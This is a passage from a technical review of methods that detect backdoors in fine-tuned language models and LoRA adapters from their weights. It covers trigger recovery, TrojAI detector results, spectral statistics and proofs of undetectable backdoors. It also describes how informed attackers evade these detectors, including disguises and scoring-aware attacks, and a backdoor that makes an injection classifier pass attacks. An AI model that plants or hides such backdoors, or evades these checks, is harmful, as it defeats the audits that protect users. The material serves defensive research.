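The weight method ranked a target word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The decoder made a large difference. With the logit lens, the ranks for the ordinary versions ran from 3 to 62, and the J++-lens gave better ranks in every setting. The output method did as well on three ordinary backdoors but failed on the hidden versions of all three. The activation method reached the top ten in only one setting, whichever decoder it used.

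The control column matters most for the harmful-request backdoor, which removes a behaviour instead of adding one, so the target words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". After LoRA training, a refusal word ranked second in the control too, so the method had detected a change in how the model refuses, not a trigger that switches refusal off. For the fully fine-tuned version, the gap between backdoor and control was modest. Without the two LoRA settings, the score is nine out of ten.

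These ranks are useful only for comparing methods, because a real auditor does not know which words to look for. An auditor would have to read the top of each list and decide whether "whale" is suspicious. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably produce the same list.

The backdoors were also relatively easy to find because they appeared in 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. If a few poisoned examples were mixed into a large, legitimate dataset, the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of poisoned examples. They trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

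### Reading the trigger from the weights

The directions so far describe what a layer writes to the residual stream, which should reveal the hidden behaviour. To find the trigger, an analyst can look at the matrices that read from the stream. In the simple case of one repeated input, ΔM has v as its input direction, so the right singular vectors of ΔM for a reading matrix should point towards whatever the model learned to detect.

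Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every token by how closely its representation matched these input directions. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six ordinary backdoored models, but in the controls for those four it also ranked first twice, second once and third once. In the other two backdoored models, "hate" and "whale" came first, probably because the answers repeated them often. A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to detect a word, but the auditor still has to test whether the word triggers any behavior.

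Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a more selective method that never runs the suspect model. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's, for the reading matrices in the early layers. Both models must come from the same original. Call the difference D.
2. For each token k, run the original model to find the vector x_k that the token produces at that layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings.
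3. Compute the raw score s(k) = ‖D·x_k‖, which measures how much the difference affects that token.
4. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and find each token's mean and standard deviation.
5. Convert the raw score to z(k) = (s(k) − mean) / standard deviation.
6. Take each token's highest z at any of the layers, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

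The raw score draws on the whole spectrum of D instead of a few top directions. If D has singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ, then:

s(k)² = σ₁²(v₁·x_k)² + σ₂²(v₂·x_k)² + …

Standardising is essential because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same directions. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose the token "the" scores 9 in the suspect model, while its scores in clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The token "ledger" scores only 3 in the suspect model, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.5, compared with 8 for "ledger". In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with standardisation and none without it.

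Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities. They normally corrected a user's wrong guess but agreed with it if the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring before creating the trigger phrases, which makes the result more credible, though the 14 models used only six different phrases. The method also succeeded despite the decoys, whereas the simpler search by Petrowitsch and colleagues was tested without them. All the models learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5 per cent of the training examples, and none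 had more than 0.5 billion weights.

The trace is correlated with the backdoor but is not its mechanism. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method also returned the trigger for a model that had lost its backdoor in further training. The trace can still be useful. In tests on six earlier trigger phrases, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 5 per cent on average without reducing accuracy.

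Khilar also used the highest z to decide whether a model had a backdoor. This wrongly flagged two clean models that had been trained more slowly than the reference models. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed both false alarms. Unlike classifiers trained on known bad models, the method needs only clean examples, but they have to have been trained at a similar speed to the suspect model.

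### Attackers who know the method

All three groups acknowledge that an informed attacker can evade their methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two disguises aimed at weight analysis, which pushed the whale words from 1st place to 101st and 261st, while the output method still ranked those words first. Methods that analyze ordinary text and those that analyze weights therefore miss different things, which is a good reason to use both, but an attacker could try to combine the disguises.

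Khilar built an attack using knowledge of the scoring formula. It prevented recovery of the trigger in both trigger designs tested, and the backdoor kept its full strength. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer in every case, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

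Better methods would not help detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues defined a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even with all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access.

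Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to show that black-box undetectable backdoors are possible for any type of model. They also built white-box undetectable backdoors for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the official training procedure but secretly rigs the random numbers it uses, so an inspector who checks the procedure finds nothing wrong.

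The proofs rely on problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. One is sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction of slightly unusual variance that involves only a few coordinates. Ordinary PCA misses such a direction when the signal is weak, just as it misses very rare poison in training data.

Later work extends the result to larger networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pretrained image classifiers with many layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models but relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

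*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers. No test of the weights, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million inputs to 100 numbers would put that limit near 1 per cent. The backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output.

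These attackers rig the random numbers or write the weights themselves. Someone who plants a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data has less control, because the trigger rule reaches the model only through labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits how well the rule can be hidden. If a training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that reacts to triggers, then running the procedure and checking whether the model reacts to a new input is a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule the same way. It follows that if no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it.

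Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and a defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions with secret weights, both accuracies stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. Here the attacker's model had memorised much of its training data without learning the rule.

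The theorem concerns reconstructing a rule from labelled triggers, which an auditor of an unknown model usually does not have. It also does not apply if the attacker edits the weights directly, as anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model can. So although the impossibility proofs do not rule out finding poisoned fine-tunes from ΔW, no proof guarantees that it will work.

### Access, cost and scale

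The output method needs only the scores that the suspect model and its original give to possible next tokens, and the activation method needs the internal activations of both. The other methods need the weights of both models. The monitor also needs tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and has to run alongside the model. Khilar's method needs about six clean models fine-tuned from the same original, which an auditor may have to train.

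These methods need little computation. The monitor requires one SVD for each of 64 matrices in a 32-layer model. After that, comparing a token with 1,280 directions of 4,096 numbers takes about 5 million multiplications, less than a thousandth of the number an 8-billion-weight model uses to process that token. Fitting a J-lens takes thousands of backward passes per text but only has to happen once per original model. Khilar's scan takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card to prepare the token vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000, and it can reuse those vectors for every suspect.

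Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models with 7 billion weights and used it to describe models with up to 8 billion. The comparison of weight, activation and output methods used a single model with 4 billion weights, and Khilar tested the final method on models with up to 0.5 billion.

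## Classifying models and adapters as clean or backdoored from weight statistics

Public repositories hold far too many adapters for an auditor to inspect each weight difference direction by direction. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number on sites such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. Screening them all would require a test that takes seconds and works without running the model, since nobody knows which trigger to try. Weight statistics can give each adapter a score, but the score doesn't reveal what the backdoor does or which words trigger it.

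### From weights to a verdict

Most of these detectors learn from examples what backdoored weights look like. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect or train many models of the same design, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Reduce each weight matrix, or each ΔW, to a few statistics, such as its size and its largest singular values.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
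4. Use further labelled models to choose the score above which a model counts as suspect.
5. Compute the same statistics for a new model and compare its score with the threshold.

Statistics are also easier to compare across networks than raw weights. Two networks that start from different random weights may store the same feature in different neurons, so entries at the same position in their weight matrices may not correspond. Averages, norms and singular values don't depend on the order of the neurons. In convolutional layers, the weights form a four-dimensional block that the analyst must flatten into a matrix before applying SVD, and different ways of flattening it give different singular values.

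### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest set of results comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology trained clean and backdoored models for a task, gave research teams a labelled set of models and ran the teams' detectors on others that it had kept hidden.

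One team computed the minimum, maximum, average, spread and skew of the weights, several norms, the rank, the largest singular values and the spectral entropy for whole layers or single channels. It passed these statistics to classifiers that combine many decision trees. The table compares the AUC of these classifiers with that of a linear classifier and the best of the other detectors, where Reese and colleagues give those figures.

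| Round | Task of the models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
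| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Success in one round did not guarantee success in the next, even on the same kind of task. In the third malware round, the weight-statistics detector's probabilities were also unreliable, a weakness that AUC does not measure. TrojAI scored detectors on cross-entropy too, which penalises confident mistakes and for which lower scores are better. The detector scored 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by assigning every model a 50 per cent probability of being backdoored.

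These results do not show how much the singular values contributed, because the classifier also used many simpler statistics. Another team's classifier relied on histograms of weights and eigenvalues. It had an AUC of 0.98 on a reinforcement-learning round but only 0.67 on the first malware round, where a network given the raw weights reached 0.80.

### Giving the weights straight to a linear classifier

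The linear classifier in the table uses no spectrum, so it is a useful comparison. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weighted sum of individual weights could separate clean models from backdoored ones. When all the models came from the same original, they first subtracted its weights. They then divided each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries, kept the 25 matrices that best separated the two groups, and chose the 1,000 most informative weights within them. A logistic regression converted a weighted sum of these into a probability that the model was backdoored.

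Selecting 1,000 weights out of millions using only a few models risks picking weights that separate clean from backdoored models by chance. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, the best of 10 million irrelevant weights would have an AUC of about 0.93. The classifier therefore has to be tested on models that played no part in the selection. On TrojAI's test models, its AUC was 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.99 in an image-classification round, but only 0.52 in the next object-detection round.

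Huster and colleagues also tested the idea that a backdoored network needs larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries (or, equivalently, of its squared singular values). For one type of network in the image-classification round, the average norm separated clean from backdoored networks no better than guessing. A classifier that used the norm of each matrix separately was right 64 per cent of the time.

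Networks can have their neurons in different orders, so Huster and colleagues sorted the entries of each weight matrix by value, which discards their positions but makes the networks comparable. For networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. For networks fine-tuned from a common original, whose neurons still line up, sorting lowered the AUC, in one group from 1.00 to 0.80. The researchers also tried representations based on singular vectors, but none reliably outperformed sorting.

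### Larger models are harder to judge

TrojAI's weight-statistics detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that many tiny weight changes can produce a strong backdoor in a large network, while a small network needs a few bigger changes that stand out. By the same reasoning, a backdoor should be hardest to find in a large network trained on an easy task, because many of its weights contribute little to that task.

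They advise caution about this trend for two reasons. Larger models have more matrices and so produce more statistics, and a classifier with more inputs needs more example models to avoid fitting noise. The larger models also had different architectures, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others, whatever their size. The decline might therefore reflect a shortage of training examples as much as backdoors being harder to detect in larger models.

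### Five statistics for a LoRA adapter

LoRA adapters seem better suited to this approach, because the adapter file contains ΔW and nothing else. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examined the changes to the four matrices of one attention layer. The query and key matrices determine how heavily each token draws on the others, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. For each matrix they compute five statistics:

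- the largest singular value of ΔW, σ₁
- its Frobenius norm
- the energy share, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), where r is the adapter's rank
- the spectral entropy of the singular values, this time without dividing by log k
- the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The following two adapters of rank 4 are equally large but have very different spectra:

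| | Adapter A | Adapter B |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| Frobenius norm | √52 = 7.2 | √52 = 7.2 |
| Energy share | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Shares of the sum | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.35 |

The entropy of A is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. The maximum for four singular values is ln 4, or 1.39. The detector calculates "energy" from unsquared singular values, although the term usually refers to squared values, which would give A's largest singular value a share of 49/52, or 94 per cent.

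Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a single direction to dominate a backdoored adapter's weights, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple. GradSentry, by contrast, assumes that the gradient of one poisoned example has a flatter spectrum than usual. Both can be true if a single example pushes the weights in many directions but only the push shared by all the poisoned examples builds up over training.

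The four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter, which are the inputs to a logistic regression. If the scores of the clean and poisoned validation adapters do not overlap, the threshold is set a quarter of the way up the gap between them.

### A perfect score on three models

The benchmark covers Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. The clean adapters came from eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics, code and sentiment classification. The poisoned ones responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1, 3 or 5 per cent of their training data was poisoned. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

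No single statistic did as well. The next table gives the AUC of each one on its own, averaged over the four matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Concentration was more informative than size, as the theory predicts. But the best statistic on Llama was kurtosis, which depends on the individual entries, not the singular values.

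The test was easier than screening a public repository would be, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as those the detector had learned from, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The paper also does not state which data the poisoned adapters learned their ordinary task from. If that data or the training settings differed from those of the clean adapters, the detector could have learned to recognise that difference rather than the backdoor.

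Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the top singular direction of the change in Llama's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. At 5 per cent poison, a token from the backdoor's response, "HACKED", ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, it was nearly always missing from the list, as it was for clean adapters, yet the classifier made no mistakes at any poison rate. Some other difference must separate the lightly poisoned adapters from the clean ones, but the experiments do not identify it.

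### Update size works at 1.5 billion weights and fails at 7 billion

In May 2026, Lelle reached almost the opposite conclusion about size and concentration. The adapters in that study classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes a poisoned adapter label an injection as harmless. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 23 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

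Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle calculated the typical size of an entry in each change (the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries) and measured how much this size varied across the matrices. This variation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. The average size did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.98. Measures of how far the top singular value stands out from the others had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64.

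The data do not quite justify Lelle's decisive rejection of the idea that a backdoor concentrates in a few directions. Spectral entropy also measures concentration, and in the MLP matrices it separated poisoned from clean adapters with an AUC of 0.92. The poisoned adapters had lower entropy, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would expect.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, the AUC of the size statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.64. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried reached only 0.70. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, now affected the size statistic more than poisoning did. At 1.5 billion weights, poisoning had raised the statistic by about 4.4 per cent, and the standard deviation among clean adapters was about 1.1 per cent. At 7 billion, the rise was 0.9 per cent and the standard deviation was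 3.4 per cent.

Even the perfect result on the smaller model was fragile. The lowest-scoring poisoned adapter scored only about 1 per cent above the highest-scoring clean one. Another adapter, trained on just five poisoned examples, had no working backdoor but scored higher than the average adapter trained on 20. The statistic may therefore reflect the contradictory labels in the training data, or some other difference between training runs, rather than the backdoor itself.

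The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is easy to correct because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank.

### Why the studies might disagree

The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 2 to 3 billion | 1.5 and 7 billion |
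| Matrices the adapter changes | 4, in one attention layer | 196, in every layer |
| Clean adapters per model | 450, from eight datasets | 4, from one dataset |
| Effect of the backdoor | Produces "HACKED" | Switches one label to another |
| Detector | 20 statistics combined | One statistic at a time |

The choice of tasks probably explains why update size worked in only one of the studies. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data, so an increase of a few per cent from poisoning was visible. Adapters for different tasks, such as mathematics and sentiment classification, are likely to differ in size by far more than that, which would hide the increase. Public repositories contain adapters for many tasks, so update size looks like a poor test for backdoors there, even for small models.

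The choice of layers may explain the difference in concentration. Lelle used activation patching to copy a clean adapter's activations into a poisoned one. Patching the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent, while patching the attention values never took it below 47 per cent, so the backdoor evidently operated through the MLPs. The adapters in the other study could not change the MLPs, so the whole backdoor had to fit into four attention matrices, where it would be easier to see. The type of backdoor could also explain the difference, because producing a new word requires the adapter to learn a response it would never otherwise give, whereas Lelle's adapters already used both labels.

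Combining statistics might recover some of the signal at 7 billion weights, as it did on the three smaller models, where single statistics mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Lelle's data can't show whether it would, because four clean adapters are too few to train and test a classifier that uses 20 statistics.

With only four clean adapters, the reported figures are also imprecise. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would often have an AUC anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 on four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, so the 0.64 is compatible with both chance and a moderately useful detector. The data do rule out perfect separation, since 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Lelle's check on Llama 3.2 1B is even weaker evidence. Four measures had an AUC of 1.00, but with three clean and three poisoned adapters, a meaningless statistic would separate the two groups perfectly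 one time in ten.

The comparison between the two Qwen models is also confounded by the number of poisoned training examples. All 30 poisoned adapters for the smaller model were trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while 15 of the 19 for the larger model were trained on 15 or fewer, because the larger model learns the backdoor from fewer examples. This difference may explain part of the lost signal, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the larger model's three adapters with 25 or more poisoned examples scored at most barely higher than the top clean adapter.

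Lelle recommends running the adapter instead. One test puts various phrases in front of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the labels. It also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same threshold. But the phrases included references to other RFC documents, which also set off this backdoor. Without those references, the test missed 13 to 17 per cent of the poisoned adapters on the smaller model.

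### What a convincing test would need

The number of clean adapters limits what a test can show about false alarms. If the threshold is the highest score among four clean adapters, a fifth trained in the same way has a one in five chance of exceeding it. For each of the three small models, the benchmark had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. At that rate, a site with 100,000 clean adapters would flag about 6,000 of them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

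Those adapters should also vary in task, rank, learning rate, training length and choice of layers. Reese and colleagues found that batch size, learning rate and number of epochs affected how well TrojAI's detectors worked, and Khilar's method wrongly flagged clean models that had only trained more slowly. Some of the clean adapters should be trained on the trigger phrases paired with normal answers, like Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. Otherwise a detector may learn to recognise unusual phrases in the training data rather than backdoors.

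A detector should be tested on backdoors that differ from those it was trained on. Researchers in TrojAI tried this with small classifiers of clothing pictures, training the sorted linear classifier on one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and testing it on another. It still reached an AUC of up to 0.99. Results on language models were less encouraging. In one round, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores on the official test models, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and fell to about chance in the worst case. In a later round on instruction-following models, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6. Not all of these detectors were based on weights, but they too had to generalise. A convincing test would also include attackers who know the statistics and train their adapters to look normal, which neither LoRA study tried.

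### Access, cost and scale

The analyst needs the weights of the suspect model or adapter, but not its training data or the trigger. A LoRA adapter can be classified without its base model. Building a detector, however, requires a collection of labelled examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 adapters to build each detector, and a new base model requires a new collection.

Screening itself is usually fast. Lelle's size statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. The singular values of a rank-16 adapter can be computed from a 16 by 16 matrix, without decomposing the full ΔW. In most TrojAI rounds, the weight-statistics detector processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes, but the object-detection round took 34 hours because of the many features and eigenvalues.

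These studies separated clean from backdoored adapters on language models with up to about 3 billion weights. Lelle's attempt on a model with 7 billion weights failed. Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

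## Judging a model's training from the spectrum of its weights

Detectors trained on labelled models need a new set of examples for every base model. Another line of work uses the known spectrum of a random matrix as its baseline, which requires no examples. A network's weights are random before training, so any departure from that spectrum must come from training. Some researchers think the shape of the departure indicates how well the training went.

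### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M and the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Since the columns are unrelated, one might expect every eigenvalue of (1/N)WᵀW to equal σ². In fact, chance correlations between the columns spread the eigenvalues out. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind fill the range between two edges:

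λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²

Here γ = M/N is the aspect ratio. With γ = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. A 4,000 by 1,000 layer of random weights therefore has some eigenvalues nine times as large as others, although none of its directions reflects anything learned. With γ = 0.02, the same formula gives the chance variance of 1.3 that hid the rarest poison among 5,000 images with 100-dimensional representations.

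Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that chance moves the largest eigenvalue by at most about 0.02 in the layers they studied. The upper edge, λ₊, is therefore sharp, and an eigenvalue well above it is strong evidence of learning.

The reverse does not hold, because a weak learned direction stays hidden among the random ones. Suppose training adds an extra variance θ along a single direction. An eigenvalue separates from the rest only if

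θ > σ²√γ

With γ = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A direction with θ = 0.4 produces no outlier, so a matrix's spectrum can look random even when the matrix contains something the network has learned. Above the threshold, the outlier appears at (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), so a direction with θ = 1 produces an eigenvalue of 2.5, just beyond the edge at 2.25.

### From random weights to heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney compared trained networks with this baseline and found that they depart from it in two ways. LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network from 1998 that they retrained, follows the law closely in the layer they examined. The bulk of its eigenvalues ends near 3.5, a few lie just beyond, and clear outliers run from 5 to about 25. In AlexNet, the law fits badly or not at all, and the eigenvalues tail off gradually with no visible edge. Nearly all the larger networks they examined looked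 like AlexNet.

They arranged these patterns into five phases of training plus a pathological sixth:

| Phase | Eigenvalues of the weight matrix |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Follow the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie just above the upper edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | Several lie far above the edge, and the rest still follow the law |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge remains, and the tail follows a power law |
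| Rank-collapse | One or a few dominate, and most others are close to zero |

Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything that discourages a network from memorising its training data, and they argue that ordinary training does this on its own by building correlations of every size into the weights. As evidence, they trained a miniature AlexNet with different batch sizes (the number of examples behind each weight update). Reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 changed the spectra of its layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose as well. They needed extreme penalties on the weights to produce rank-collapse.

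### Alpha and the choice of cut-off

A single number, α, describes the tail. In a power law, the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The number of eigenvalues above 20 is half the number above 10 when α = 2, but only an eighth when α = 4.

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that came out of this theory, fits alpha to each layer without any data. It computes the eigenvalues, chooses a cut-off λ_min where the tail begins, and fits a power law to the n eigenvalues above it. In its simplest form, the fit is:

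α = 1 + n / (ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min))

Alpha depends on the cut-off above which eigenvalues are counted as part of the tail. If the largest eigenvalues are 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, a cut-off of 2 includes all five and gives an alpha of 2.19, while a cut-off of 3.5 includes only three and gives 2.58. The standard procedure tries many cut-offs and keeps the one whose curve fits best, but alpha still depends on which one is chosen. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) varied the cut-off for a typical trained network from the top 30 per cent of eigenvalues to the top 5 per cent, and alpha ranged from 1.47 to 1.87.

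Users judge a layer's training by comparing its alpha with fixed limits. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes the usual rule, under which a layer is healthy if its alpha is between 2 and 4, overfitted if it is below 2, and under-trained if it is above 4. Martin and Mahoney found that the fitting method works reasonably well only for alpha from 1.5 to about 3.5, so it is less reliable near 4, the limit for under-training.

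Of the layers they fitted, 24 in image models and 82 in language-processing models, more than 80 per cent had an alpha between 2 and 4. Because most published networks fall in this range, an alpha outside it can reveal a badly trained layer, but the range is of little use for judging which of two decent models is better. AlexNet's three fully connected layers have alphas of 2.25 to 3.02, while the only such layer in ResNet-152, a network from 2015, has an alpha of 3.52. By the theory, ResNet-152 should be the worse model, but it is far more accurate.

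### Does alpha track quality?

Comparisons within one family of models look better. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that a 2021 study of image models found strong correlations between heavy-tail measures and accuracy within families. They recomputed the measures with the old version of WeightWatcher, first on that study's model files and then on the current ones. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy, which should be close to −1 for a useful measure because lower values are supposed to mean better models. Weighted alpha is alpha multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

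| Models | Alpha | Weighted alpha | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, old files | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, old files | −0.70 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| VGG, old files | 0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| These three together | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.88 |
| DenseNet, current files | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| ResNet, current files | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Eight families together, current files | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

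Plain alpha predicted accuracy poorly even on the old weight files, and among the VGG networks its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign. Weighted alpha predicted accuracy very well on the old files, but so did the Frobenius norm, which measures the size of the weights and not the shape of the spectrum's tail. Weighted alpha and the Frobenius norm both mostly failed on the current files, which developers have tuned further for accuracy.

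Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The DenseNet family has four members and the ResNet family five, and each ResNet is deeper and more accurate than the one before. Any statistic that changes steadily with depth would rank the ResNets perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with training quality.

### Label noise and hyperparameters

Loftus varied the possible causes one at a time. In the first experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits at 21 levels of label noise, from 0 to 100 per cent random labels, with three training runs at each level. Loftus then predicted test accuracy at each level from a line fitted to the other 20. In the second experiment, all the labels were correct, and 180 networks differed in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each measure explained.

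| Measure | Varying label noise | Varying hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of one middle layer | 98.4% | 16.7% |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Total size of all weights | 4.4% | 21.9% |

Alpha tracked the damage from bad labels almost perfectly. Among networks with good labels, it predicted accuracy only weakly, and slightly worse than the size of the weights did. The accuracy of the 180 networks varied only from 91.1 to 98.6 per cent, which left little variation to predict, but Loftus reports the same failure on CIFAR-10, where accuracy varied from 62.7 to 78.8 per cent.

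The outlier threshold helps explain the success with label noise. A layer needs a modest number of strong directions to tell ten digits apart. Random labels have no common pattern, so the network has to store examples one by one, which takes many directions. In the first layer of a network trained on correct labels, 33 of the 512 eigenvalues lay above the random edge, compared with 389 when the labels were completely random.

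Loftus also used alpha to estimate label noise, after calibrating it on networks trained with known shares of random labels. On versions of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling mistakes, the method estimated noise of about 9 per cent with an error of 3 per cent, and noise of about 40 per cent with an error of 9 per cent. The second estimate was too low, probably because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while the calibration used random mistakes.

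Loftus argues that the signal concentrates at a bottleneck, where the network compresses information most. But in ResNet-18, the largest network tested, the layer with the strongest compression has only ten eigenvalues, too few to fit a tail, and the best predictor was the effective rank of a layer in the middle. A user with a new network design would have to find the right layer and statistic by experiment.

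### The free-energy account

These correlations lacked a statistical explanation, so Wilson and colleagues tried to provide one. They start from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the correct training answers given the model's learned features, averaged over all possible weights in the last layer. Free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower free energy is better.

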